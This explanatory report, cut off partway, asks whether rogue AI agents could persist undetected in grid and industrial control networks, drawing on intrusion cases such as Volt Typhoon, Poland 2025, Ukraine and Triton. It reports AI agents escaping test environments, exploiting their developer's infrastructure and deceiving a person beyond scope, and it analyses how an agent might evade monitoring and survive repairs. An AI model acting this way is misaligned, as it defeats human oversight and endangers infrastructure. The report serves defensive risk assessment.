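# Could autonomous AI agents persist inside industrial control and grid networks?

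## What are industrial control networks, and what would it mean for an AI agent to persist in one?

Industrial control networks link the computers that run physical equipment, such as the breakers of a power grid, the pumps of a water works or the machines on a factory line. Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that handles an office's e-mail, billing and records. An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens, servers and links that run one industrial process. A company loses data or working hours when its office IT fails, but an OT failure can cut off a town's electricity or injure someone standing next to a machine.

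Human hackers already get into these networks, and in some utilities they have stayed for months before anyone found them. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the newest survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, recorded its largest one-year jump in such incidents. AI agents also became possible intruders in 2026, after several broke out of their developers' test environments. Whether one could stay unnoticed in a network that runs a grid or a factory depends on how engineers build those networks and on what "agent" and "persist" mean.

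### One measurement and one command

Suppose the current on a power line rises. A sensor at the substation measures it and passes the value to a protective relay, a device that watches the line and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. A remote terminal unit (RTU), which reports for the whole substation, collects the value from the relay and sends it by cable, radio, cellular link or satellite to a control centre that may be many miles away. A server there polls each site in turn. The 2023 Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 5 and 60 seconds as example polling intervals. The server stores the reading, shows it on the operator's screen and saves a copy in a historian, a database of past measurements. Engineers call this arrangement, in which a central server supervises scattered sites, SCADA (supervisory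 control and data acquisition).

A command travels the other way. The operator clicks on a breaker, the server sends the instruction to the RTU, the breaker opens, and a later poll confirms that it opened. In an emergency, the relay acts on its own programming, without the control centre.

In a factory, where distances are shorter, a programmable logic controller (PLC) usually handles local control. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment in a fixed, repeating cycle. Engineers program it from an engineering workstation, usually an ordinary Windows computer running the manufacturer's software.

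Office staff also want the readings, for billing and planning. Good practice is to put a small, firewalled network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the two networks. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies, advises operators to copy the historian's data one way into the DMZ and let office computers query only the copy.

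Manufacturers and maintenance firms also look after equipment remotely, usually through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection over the internet. The NCSC wants these contractors to connect to an intermediary computer in the buffer zone, which relays the session, so that nobody outside connects to the equipment directly.

Many sites have a shorter path from the internet to their control equipment. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national incident-response team, describes the unstaffed substations that connect wind and solar farms to the Polish grid. Each had an RTU, relays, links to the grid operator and a single device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. That device was exposed to the internet and required only a password. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 of these farms. The grid operators lost contact with the sites, but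 the turbines and panels kept generating power. Polish grid operators typically require simple serial links between these substations and their own control systems, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to reach the grid operator's network.

### The layered model, and why real networks depart from it

Engineers usually describe industrial control networks with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University drew up in the early 1990s. It sorts equipment into six levels by function.

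| Level | What sits there | In the electric utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Corporate networks | Company-wide servers |
| 4 | Local business networks | Office computers, billing |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Historian |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA server, operator screens |
| 1 | Local controllers | RTU, PLC, protective relay |
| 0 | Field devices | Current sensor, breaker |

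The model is useful for security because it supports segmentation, which means dividing the network into zones and restricting traffic between them. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer can never connect directly to a controller. The lower levels depend heavily on segmentation because, as SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* explains, devices further down have more power over the physical process and fewer protections of their own.

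The model was not intended as a security design, though, and it did not include the buffer zone. It also dates from a time when many plants had an "air gap", meaning no connection at all between OT and the office. Few have one now, because companies want live production data, remote maintenance saves labour and travel, and some manufacturers manage their equipment from the cloud. At a 2019 industry debate on whether the model was dead, Brad Hegrat argued that it was, because IT and OT had converged. Joel Langill conceded that it was dead as a network architecture but defended the layering, because it still shows which parts depend on which. It seems right to use the model this way, as a map of functions, without assuming that a plant's network actually separates the layers.

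Operational technology (OT) networks are often poorly separated from a company's other networks. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices commonly share segments with other company equipment. *Launched* (Dragos, 2026), a summary of the OT security firm's yearly findings, reports poor separation of IT and OT in 81 percent of the firm's assessments. Dragos' clients are not a random sample, but Forescout's figures also suggest that poor separation is common. Some connections are missing from network drawings, and the NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside the plant.

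NIST notes that operators differ considerably in how they control outbound traffic from the control network. Some restrict it as tightly as inbound traffic, and others barely manage it. This matters more for an AI agent than for most intruders, because an agent that depends on a model hosted elsewhere must be able to send traffic out of the network.

### What sets OT apart for an intruder and a defender

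Office computers last three to five years, while NIST puts the life of OT at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* says owners depend on a manufacturer's firmware for 15 to 30 years. Much of this equipment runs software that its maker no longer patches. When a patch does exist, both the manufacturer and the operator have to test it, and the operator then has to schedule the installation in a plant that plans outages days or weeks ahead. Rebooting a machine that behaves oddly is routine in an office, but in a plant it may mean stopping production.

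All of that favours an intruder who is already inside, and so does the shortage of records. Older controllers may lack error logging, encryption or even password protection, and often have no spare memory for adding them. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, only about one in eight organisations could see every stage of an attack on their control systems, and monitoring fell sharply at Levels 2 and 1. In *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that 68 percent of the infrastructure leaders in another survey could not see every device on their networks.

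The regularity of control network traffic favours the defender. A SCADA server communicates with the same devices, in the same protocols, at the same intervals, for years, whereas people in an office visit new websites every hour. If operators have recorded the server's normal pattern and are monitoring the traffic, they can notice a departure from it far more easily than an office administrator could.

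Defenders in OT tend to watch before they intervene, because safety comes first. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, and a system that automatically blocks suspicious traffic might block a command that a plant needs. Some manufacturers also withdraw support if the owner installs outside security software without approval.

### What counts as a rogue agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, define AI agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own using AI models. Most current agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program. The model reads a description of the situation and produces the next step. The program carries out that step, for instance on a command line or web page, and feeds the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is done or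 something stops it. The program can be tiny, but the strongest models are very large and run on specialised chips in data centres.

Industrial networks seldom host capable language models today, and one running beside a controller would be unusual. CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models typically run at the business levels, 4 and 5, while the AI nearer the machinery consists mostly of small predictive models that, for example, flag unusual vibration in a generator.

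Discussions of "AI attacks" on infrastructure often conflate three situations. In the most familiar one, a hacker breaks into a network and uses AI as a tool, asking a model to write code or explain a manual. The hacker makes the decisions, and any lasting presence in the network is the hacker's.

An attacker may instead deploy an agent, choosing the target and leaving the agent to work through the steps. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the OT security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports CISA's view that new agent frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. An outsider can also direct an organisation's own agent by hijacking it with planted instructions.

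A rogue agent is an AI system that acts over many steps against the wishes of its developer and operator, with no person directing it to do so. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* explicitly separates agents that an attacker redirects from agents that take offensive action against their owner unprompted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the related term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

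There are real examples in this category. OpenAI's agents spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing infrastructure before they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Scientific American reported that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, 19 actions across 10 of 122 runs went beyond the intended scope, and one agent kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. The category's boundary can be unclear, since this agent's unwanted conduct grew out of a task its testers had given it.

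This report is about rogue agents. Attacks by hackers who use AI tools or deploy agents are only partly transferable evidence. They show what an intruder can do in an industrial network, but in those attacks people rent the servers, pay the bills and try again if the first attempt fails. A rogue agent would have to manage without that support. It might, however, start with an advantage that no outside hacker has, because companies give agents accounts and permissions to make them useful.

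### Access that lasts, and a model that keeps running

In security work, persistence means keeping access to a network through restarts, password changes and routine maintenance. A foothold is whatever provides that access, such as a stolen account, an altered setting or a piece of code. Dwell time is the period from an intruder's first access until someone discovers the intrusion. An intruder who gets in on Monday and loses all access in a restart on Tuesday has not persisted, but if nobody finds the traces until Friday, the dwell time is four days.

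Intruders who stay in a network for a long time often "live off the land," meaning they use the tools and accounts already there instead of bringing in malware. Antivirus software looks for foreign programs, so it can miss an intruder who uses an administrator's own tools. At a Polish heat and power plant that attackers also struck in December 2025, CERT Polska found traces of earlier intrusion going back to March. The intruder had used standard Windows utilities. Dragos found that in 56 percent of penetration tests, its testers abused such tools without setting off an alert.

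For a human hacker, persistence depends almost entirely on keeping access to the network. The hacker can log off for months and return with the same stolen password. An AI agent needs both access and a running model, meaning the computation that determines its next action, along with any notes recording what it has already done. Either can be lost without the other. If a technician shuts down the agent's program but misses the stolen account, the access remains with nothing to use it. If the operator changes every password while the model runs in a rented data centre, the agent is still running but has lost the network. An agent fully persists inside an industrial network only if both the access and the model last, or if something reliably brings the model back to access that has lasted.

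### The five conditions

An agent that persists in this sense has to do five things.

1. It has to get in. A contractor's stolen password for remote maintenance is the plain example, and a common one: Dragos found compromised VPN or intermediary-computer credentials in 73 percent of all the incidents it has ever handled.
2. It has to have somewhere to run. An engineering workstation can run ordinary programs. A twenty-year-old PLC, with just enough memory for its control cycle, has no room for a language model.
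3. It has to reach its model, or do without contact. If the boundary firewall blocks every outbound connection, a small program that relies on a model in a distant data centre gets no further instructions.
4. It has to survive restarts and repairs. When a technician replaces a failed server and rebuilds it from a clean copy, anything that lived only on the old machine is gone.
5. It has to go unnoticed. A server that has polled the same forty devices for years suddenly contacts a forty-first, and an operator looks into it.

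Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. Computers such as operator stations, SCADA servers and engineering workstations have room for an agent's program, but NIST also suggests installing monitoring software on them. Controllers are monitored the least but have the least room. Keeping the model outside the plant removes most of the need for computing power inside it, but messages then have to cross the boundary of a network whose traffic hardly varies from day to day.

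## How long have hackers stayed unnoticed in utility networks?

Three of the five conditions also apply to human hackers, who have to get in, survive repairs and go unnoticed, so past intrusions show how hard an agent might find them. Some hackers have stayed in utility networks for nine months or more before anyone found them. For a handful of these cases, investigators have published enough detail to establish roughly when the hackers got in, which machines they used and what gave them away.

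Published dwell times, the periods between a break-in and its discovery, can be too short. Investigators date the break-in from the earliest suspicious entry in the surviving logs, so they miss any earlier access that left no trace or whose logs no longer exist.

### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is a small public utility serving two Massachusetts towns with about 15,000 people. It owns no power stations or transmission lines. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the FBI phoned its general manager, Nick Lawler, and told him that hackers were in his network. Lawler later told the American Public Power Association, a trade body, that the caller wanted him to click on a link and that he thought it was a scam. He called the FBI's local office to check, and federal agents came to the utility the following Monday.

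The hackers belonged to Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. China denies involvement. The hackers got in through a firewall with a known flaw. Lawler told The Register that the manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor responsible for the firewall had not installed it by August 2023. The utility has since dismissed the contractor.

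Dragos, which worked on the case, says the hackers arrived in February 2023 and stayed for more than 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. That figure probably includes some time after the discovery, because only 289 days had passed when the FBI called, even if the hackers arrived on 1 February. They therefore went unnoticed for between 260 and 290 days.

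Accounts differ on how the hackers were found. Dragos had begun installing sensors on the utility's OT network that August, and Lyons credits these with detecting unexpected traffic to China. According to the trade association, the FBI called first, and the sensors then helped the utility confirm the breach and trace the hackers' movements. Dragos' case study also says its analysts sped up their work after the intrusion had already been discovered. Without the call, the hackers would probably have stayed longer.

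The hackers stayed a little longer anyway, because federal officials asked the utility to leave the flaw open so that they could watch them. That made Lawler more uneasy than anything before it. The hackers were out about a week before Christmas. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch to avoid copying over a hidden way in from the old one.

News outlets and analysts disagree about which part of the network the hackers occupied. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* and *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the think tank CSIS, place them in the OT network. Dragos's case study describes only lasting access to the utility's network and activity "close to the utility's OT". It also lists the mixing of IT and OT traffic on one network among the utility's existing problems. Lawler says the hackers reached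 the utility's servers but compromised nothing related to its substation or engineering. CBS News, in *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, likewise reports that investigators caught them before they had operational control.

The case study is the best source because Dragos had the traffic records. On that evidence, the hackers were working from ordinary servers, with no real barrier between those servers and the control equipment. Lawler's network was "flat", so anyone with an administrator's password could reach all of it. The published evidence does not establish that the hackers were "in the OT network", but calling this an office intrusion would wrongly suggest that Littleton's office and control networks were separate.

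Dragos says the hackers collected data on OT operating procedures and the physical layout of the grid during those nine months. According to CBS News, they installed no malware and used stolen logins to pose as a legitimate employee. Dragos told The Record that it could not share much of what it knew because law enforcement operations were continuing, so the public account may be incomplete (*Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*).

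### Five years in some office networks

*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by CISA and its partners, reports signs that Volt Typhoon stayed much longer elsewhere, keeping access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years. The group's victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

The hackers may not have been active for all of that time. CISA found that once they had working accounts, they did little except study the network, and that they returned to the same organisations over several years to check and renew their access. In one case they probably copied a company's database of accounts and passwords from three servers over four years. In another they copied another company's database twice in nine months. They kept their access mainly through valid accounts, and once inside they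 used tools already on the systems ("living off the land") and rarely used malware.

CISA believes the group was preparing to disrupt physical services during a future crisis. The group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and it took diagrams and documents about control systems and electrical switchgear. In one confirmed case, it moved from the IT network into a control system and could have reached a second. CISA does not say how long the group was in the control system, so the five-year figure applies only to IT.

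In one of CISA's examples, the hackers moved between four servers at an unnamed water utility over nine months. The last server sat next to OT equipment and held saved connection settings for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The utility may be Littleton, because the length of the stay is similar and CISA mentions the same model of unpatched firewall in one of its cases. Nobody has publicly identified the utility, so it would be unwise to count it as a second independent case.

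### Poland, December 2025

The hackers who attacked Poland on 29 December 2025 wanted to destroy things. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson and says they came during snowstorms and low temperatures. According to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026), Britain and the EU have formally blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for the attacks.

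The longest stay was at a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the plant's Windows servers, paying particular attention to machines with "scada" in their names. In late July the intruder copied the plant's whole database of user accounts, then the activity stopped. Late in the year somebody returned through the plant's VPN, using accounts that needed only a password.

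CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both periods. It leans towards a single group, because the early intruder was interested in industrial systems and never used the stolen accounts in any way investigators could see. If that is right, the hackers had access for about nine months, but if two groups were involved, the attackers may have been inside for only a few weeks.

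On the morning of 29 December, the hackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, across the plant's computers. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but the plant also had endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that runs on each computer and looks for suspicious behaviour. The EDR had planted decoy files that nobody had reason to alter, and it stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines when the wiper began changing them. The hackers tried again that day with a slightly different version, which the EDR also blocked.

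The same software had recorded signs of an intruder months before the attack, including a probable attempt to steal passwords, yet the intruder (or a successor) was still able to come back. Alerts shorten an intruder's stay only if someone follows them up and closes every route in.

Nobody knows when the hackers first got into the wind and solar farms, because on the day of the attack they reset every firewall to factory settings, which wiped the logs. Some of those firewalls had previously gone unpatched for long periods. The earliest dated trace is from 8 December, when the hackers changed settings on operator computers at some sites. On 25 December they were trying to log in to controllers at others. On 29 December they damaged the RTUs, so grid operators lost contact with the farms. The farms kept generating, and CERT Polska says Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had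 stopped.

### How serial links protected the grid operator

Polish grid operators exchange data with wind farms all day, but they require serial links, which limit what a hacker at a farm can do with the connection.

On an ordinary network, any computer can try to contact any other, and a single cable may carry web pages, file transfers and remote logins. A serial link joins two devices and, in this arrangement, carries only measurements and switching commands in a fixed format. A hacker who controls the wind farm's end could send false readings or try to confuse the device at the other end, but could not use the link to browse the grid operator's servers or log in to its computers. CERT Polska's reports describe no intrusion into a grid operator's own control system.

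However, the serial rule did not keep the hackers out of every plant. On 8 August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed another victim, a smaller heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 people. The hackers had reached it from a wind farm, through equipment that complied with the rule.

The farm communicated with the grid operator through a cellular router on a private mobile network, closed to the public internet. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, a serial cable connected this router to the farm's RTU, as the grid operator required. A second cable connected the router's administration page to the farm's ordinary network, and the grid operator had no rule about this connection. The hackers used it to get onto the private mobile network, where any device could contact any other.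 One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password.

The serial link therefore protected the grid operator's control system, but another customer on the same mobile network had no such protection. CERT Polska surveyed organisations with similar arrangements and found that this configuration was common in Poland, and it believes the same is true in other countries.

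### Eleven days inside a control network

The smaller plant is the best-documented Polish case of hackers staying in OT itself. The hackers began searching the private mobile network on 18 December and got into the plant's control network during the following week. They scanned it for industrial equipment on 21 December and connected to three PLCs on Christmas Day. The plant's traffic logs recorded this activity, but nobody acted on it before the attack.

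At about 5:30 on the morning of the 29th, the hackers returned. They put the PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine shut down, and so did the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, but the hackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heat or electricity.

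Even then, the plant's staff did not realise that it had been attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and suspected a connection, but it needed more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in. The hackers had damaged the controller they came through, and the staff's repairs had erased the logs on the PLCs.

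If the hackers had done nothing on the 29th, it is hard to say when anyone would have noticed them. Without the other attacks that week to raise suspicion, the plant might have kept blaming the contractors. Unexplained faults are common enough in industry that plants have probably recorded some intrusions as maintenance problems.

### The Ukrainian grid attacks

Hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine at least three times, and investigators link all three attacks to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence.

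The hackers who cut power in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 had probably been inside the utilities' networks for six months or more. The SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, investigated the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The hackers e-mailed infected documents to office staff at three regional distribution companies. They stole passwords, learned how each company's control system worked and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote connections. Then they opened breakers from the operators' screens, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours.

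Serial links would not have prevented this. They help stop an intruder at a remote site from reaching the control centre. But these hackers already controlled the centre, and serial links would have carried their orders to open breakers like any other orders.

The attack of 17 December 2016 cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. ESET, a Slovak security company, analysed the malware in 2017 and named it Industroyer. It could send commands to substation equipment in the grid's own protocols, at a preset time and without a human operator. But it followed fixed instructions and could not have adapted to a substation that differed from what its developers expected. ESET's analysis focuses on the malware and does not establish how long the hackers had been in the network.

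The third attack came in October 2022, alongside Russian missile strikes. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023). The earliest traces of the intrusion date from June 2022. The hackers reached a server that hosted the SCADA software for the victim's substations and may have had access to it for up to three months. On 10 October they used the software's own functions to open breakers, and two days later they ran data-wiping malware in the office network.

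### Where the hackers stayed and what exposed them

| Case | First trace | Discovery | Dwell time | Part of the network | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, longest stays | Not published | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | IT | Not published |
| Littleton | February 2023 | November 2023 | About 9 months | Servers on a network shared with OT | FBI call |
| Poland, large plant | March 2025 | 29 December 2025 | About 9 months if one group | Mostly Windows servers | The hackers' attack |
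| Poland, wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | At least 3 weeks at some sites | Firewalls and substation equipment | The hackers' attack |
| Poland, smaller plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | Up to 11 days | OT | The hackers' attack |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Spring or early summer 2015 | 23 December 2015 | About 6 months or more | Office network, then OT | The hackers' attack |
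| Ukraine, 2016 | Not established | 17 December 2016 | Unknown | OT at the end | The hackers' attack |
| Ukraine, 2022 | June 2022 | October 2022 | About 4 months | IT, and a SCADA server for up to 3 months | The hackers' attack |

These cases suggest that most long stays take place in office systems and boundary devices such as firewalls. The evidence for office systems is fairly good, because the stays of nine months or more all centred on ordinary servers and user accounts. The clearest exception is Ukraine in 2022, where the hackers may have been able to reach a SCADA server for three months. Stuxnet and Triton are older exceptions, which reached industrial controllers themselves.

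For boundary devices the evidence is thinner. Hackers came in through a firewall or VPN in Littleton and at the Polish sites, but a way in is not always a place to stay. The best example of a lasting foothold in such a device comes from outside the utilities. At a Polish manufacturer attacked on the same day, CERT Polska found that the hackers had altered the firewall's settings so that their access would survive a change of passwords. (It also thinks that a language model wrote much of the wiper used there, an example of hackers using AI as a tool.)

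The published cases may be concentrated in office networks because hackers prefer to stay where there are more accounts to steal and more traffic to blend into. Or hackers may stay in OT just as often, but nobody finds them because fewer logs exist there. The published cases don't show which explanation is right, and they may be going out of date. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos reports that during 2025 Volt Typhoon began interacting directly with devices connected to OT networks and stealing sensor and operational data.

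Long stays also appear to end mostly when an outsider tips off the utility or the hackers attack. All six attacks in the table fit this pattern, as does Littleton. None of the published accounts describes a utility's routine monitoring ending a long stay. The large Polish plant comes closest because its software stopped the wiper, but only after the hackers had revealed themselves by launching it.

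Tips depend on someone outside the utility who can see many victims at once. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes a hidden network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon used to relay its traffic. Lumen, an American telecoms company, tracked this relay network for three years and alerted hundreds of affected customers. Volt Typhoon used it to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026). DiMolfetta's *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026) cites sources who say that utilities were among those affected.

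Investigators might miss a rogue agent, because it might not try to damage anything and would not necessarily share servers with a group they already follow. But if its model ran in a commercial data centre, the company hosting the model could notice the agent.

### The intrusions nobody found

All of these cases are intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. They leave out the most successful hackers, which seriously limits their use as evidence of how long a hacker can stay hidden.

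Many intrusions may be missing from the record. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told The Record that Volt Typhoon has compromised sites in the US and other NATO countries that "we will never find." He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can detect and remove the group, but that many smaller utilities, especially in water, will never be able to. Dragos sells the monitoring that these utilities lack, so his claims call for some caution, but US officials, who don't share that interest, also told The Record that any count of the group's victims is probably too low. At a 2024 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the chair said that the full extent of the campaign was unknown, partly because the hackers use methods designed to avoid detection.

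Even the victims that investigators know about seldom describe what happened. The FBI told Lawler that his utility was one of about 200 affected organisations, and it was the only one that agreed when CBS News looked for utilities willing to talk about Chinese hacking. Much of what the public knows about Volt Typhoon's behaviour inside a named utility therefore comes from one small town. The same secrecy applies to other campaigns. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, reports that court records describe a yearslong operation against targets that included American power companies, but without the dates needed to calculate how long the hackers stayed in each victim's network.

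The bias also affects how intrusions appear to end. Suppose hackers enter 20 utilities, attack five and stay hidden in the other 15, and a tip exposes one of the hidden intrusions. The public record then contains six cases, five of which ended in an attack, even though only a quarter of all the intrusions did. The real proportions are unknown, but attacks are almost certainly overrepresented in the table because sabotage is much easier to notice than an intruder who does nothing.

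The table also leaves out short, failed intrusions, because nobody writes a case study when a utility catches a hacker within an hour and resets one password. With both short failures and long successes missing, the table can show what has been possible but not the typical dwell time. People have kept access to utilities' office networks for years, and to servers beside or inside their control systems for months, but all of them could stop work and log in again later from a computer that the utility did not control.

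## Has malicious code ever stayed hidden in the controllers themselves?

Hackers have hidden code inside industrial controllers, but very few cases are public. In the two best-known cases, the hackers also relied on an ordinary Windows computer nearby. Much of the malware people associate with power grid attacks never ran in the field devices.

A controller holds two kinds of software. The manufacturer's firmware starts the device and runs its basic functions. The plant's engineers write the program, which determines when the controller opens a valve or stops a pump. They often use ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram. A hacker can change either one, or leave both alone and send the controller commands, as an operator would. Commands leave no code in the controller, so malware that only sends commands has to persist on another machine.

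### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the programs in certain Siemens controllers so that the plant's machinery ran outside its safe limits while the operators saw normal readings. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) called part of it the "first ever PLC rootkit", meaning software that conceals other software on a programmable logic controller.

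The altered code ran on the controller, but the rootkit that hid it ran on the infected Windows computer engineers used to read and write the controller's program, according to *Exploring Stuxnet's PLC Infection Process* by the American security company Symantec. An engineer who inspected the same controller from a clean computer could have seen the added code. Symantec explained in an October 2010 post how operators could check their own controllers.

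Nobody has published how long the altered programs stayed in the controllers at Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm, Stuxnet, in June 2010 after examining a customer's Windows computer in Iran that kept restarting. Symantec later identified an older version, which a malware-scanning service had received in November 2007. Some form of Stuxnet therefore went unrecognised for at least two and a half years.

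### Triton

Triton went further into the equipment than Stuxnet because the hackers behind it changed a controller's running firmware. They targeted the safety controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. These are PLCs whose only job is to shut a process down when it becomes dangerous.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the timeline. The hackers entered the refinery's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall, and reached an engineering workstation around 29 May. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers from Schneider Electric, the controller's manufacturer, blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. The hackers stayed in the network for two more months. On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers shut the refinery down again for ten days, losing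 it about $938,000 in revenue. The second shutdown led to the discovery of the malware, although a full public analysis took until the end of the year.

The hackers had access to the computers around the refinery's controllers for about three months over the summer, but their code probably spent much less time in any one controller. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, an early US government analysis that uses another name for Triton, says the controller's permanent copy of its firmware cannot be altered. The hackers could change only the copy in working memory, and CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an update of that analysis, says a full reset erases such changes. Loading a new program also deletes the code, according to Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems*.

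The controllers' design helped expose the attack. Each controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on every output, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017). In August a consistency check between the processors failed, and the controllers shut the process down, as designed. Idaho National Laboratory says the hackers triggered the malware that evening. Mandiant, which investigated for the refinery, thought the hackers had stopped the plant by accident while still developing an attack. If Mandiant is right, the hackers revealed their presence by mistake twice in nine weeks, and the refinery's engineers missed it the first time.

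Idaho National Laboratory also lists 41 early signs of the intrusion and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them in the 90 days before the attack. It estimates that noticing them could have cut the time needed to understand the attack to under ten days. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because in June the refinery had stopped, staff had a diagnosis from the manufacturer, and they had little reason to look for hackers.

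### Malware that sends commands from elsewhere

Industroyer, the malware used in the 2016 Kyiv attack, sent its commands from Windows computers in the grid company's control network. One component tried to make protective relays stop responding, but restarting the relays fixes that. ESET found no lasting change to the programs or firmware of the equipment that Industroyer commanded.

Its successor, Industroyer2, worked in much the same way. ESET and Ukraine's national incident-response team found it in April 2022 at a Ukrainian energy company, where hackers had scheduled it to cut power on 8 April. They had written the addresses of that company's equipment into the malware, so it would not have worked elsewhere without changes. The Ukrainian team said defenders prevented the blackout and that the hackers had broken in by February. The hackers had therefore stayed for about two months, again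 on ordinary computers.

The FrostyGoop attack is a partial exception. In January 2024, hackers sent false commands to the heating controllers of a district energy company in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which published the case, thinks the hackers may have entered through a router as early as April 2023. They also made a lasting change to the controllers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Firmware*, an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' methods, records that they replaced the firmware with an older version. This left the company less able to monitor its equipment, but there is no evidence that it gave the hackers a way back in.

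The same entry lists two attacks in which hackers changed firmware to break the equipment. In Ukraine in 2015, hackers overwrote the firmware of devices that connected substations to the control network, and in Poland in 2025, hackers corrupted the firmware of RTUs. Breaking a device this way takes much less understanding of it than adding a hidden function while keeping everything else working.

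### Pipedream and IOCONTROL

Pipedream is a set of tools for attacking controllers from several manufacturers, including Schneider Electric and Omron. US agencies and security companies disclosed it in April 2022, before any known attack had used it. It has no known victim and therefore no dwell time, so it shows what attackers can build but provides little evidence of how long their code could stay hidden. Part of Pipedream works through a software component that many manufacturers build into their controllers, so attackers may be able to reuse some of their work from one brand on another. This weakens the reassuring argument that they would have to start over for each brand.

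IOCONTROL is the clearest case of code that attackers designed to stay on field equipment. It is a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control a device remotely. It restarted whenever the device rebooted and received commands from a remote server. Claroty, an industrial security company, described it in December 2024 after extracting a copy from a fuel-management system, the kind that controls pumps at a petrol station. Claroty linked it to Iranian hackers and said they had used it against routers, cameras, operator screens and PLCs from a range of manufacturers.

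These devices run Linux, a general-purpose operating system, so they are more like small computers than like the older PLCs in many plants. This is probably why one backdoor could work on so many of them. Claroty's account does not establish how long IOCONTROL stayed on a typical device.

### Exposed controllers, 2023 to 2026

Most recent attacks on controllers have been much simpler. Hackers look for controllers connected directly to the internet and log in. The best-known group is CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. WaterISAC's *A Deep Dive into the Iranian-Backed CyberAv3ngers* (2025) quotes a WIRED article that calls them the Iranian government's "most active hackers focused on industrial control systems".

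In November 2023 the group attacked Israeli-made Unitronics controllers, which many American water utilities use. The hackers made no attempt to hide. They left a message on the screens that began "You have been hacked", as the FBI reported at the time. They compromised at least 75 devices and replaced the ladder logic on them with their own.

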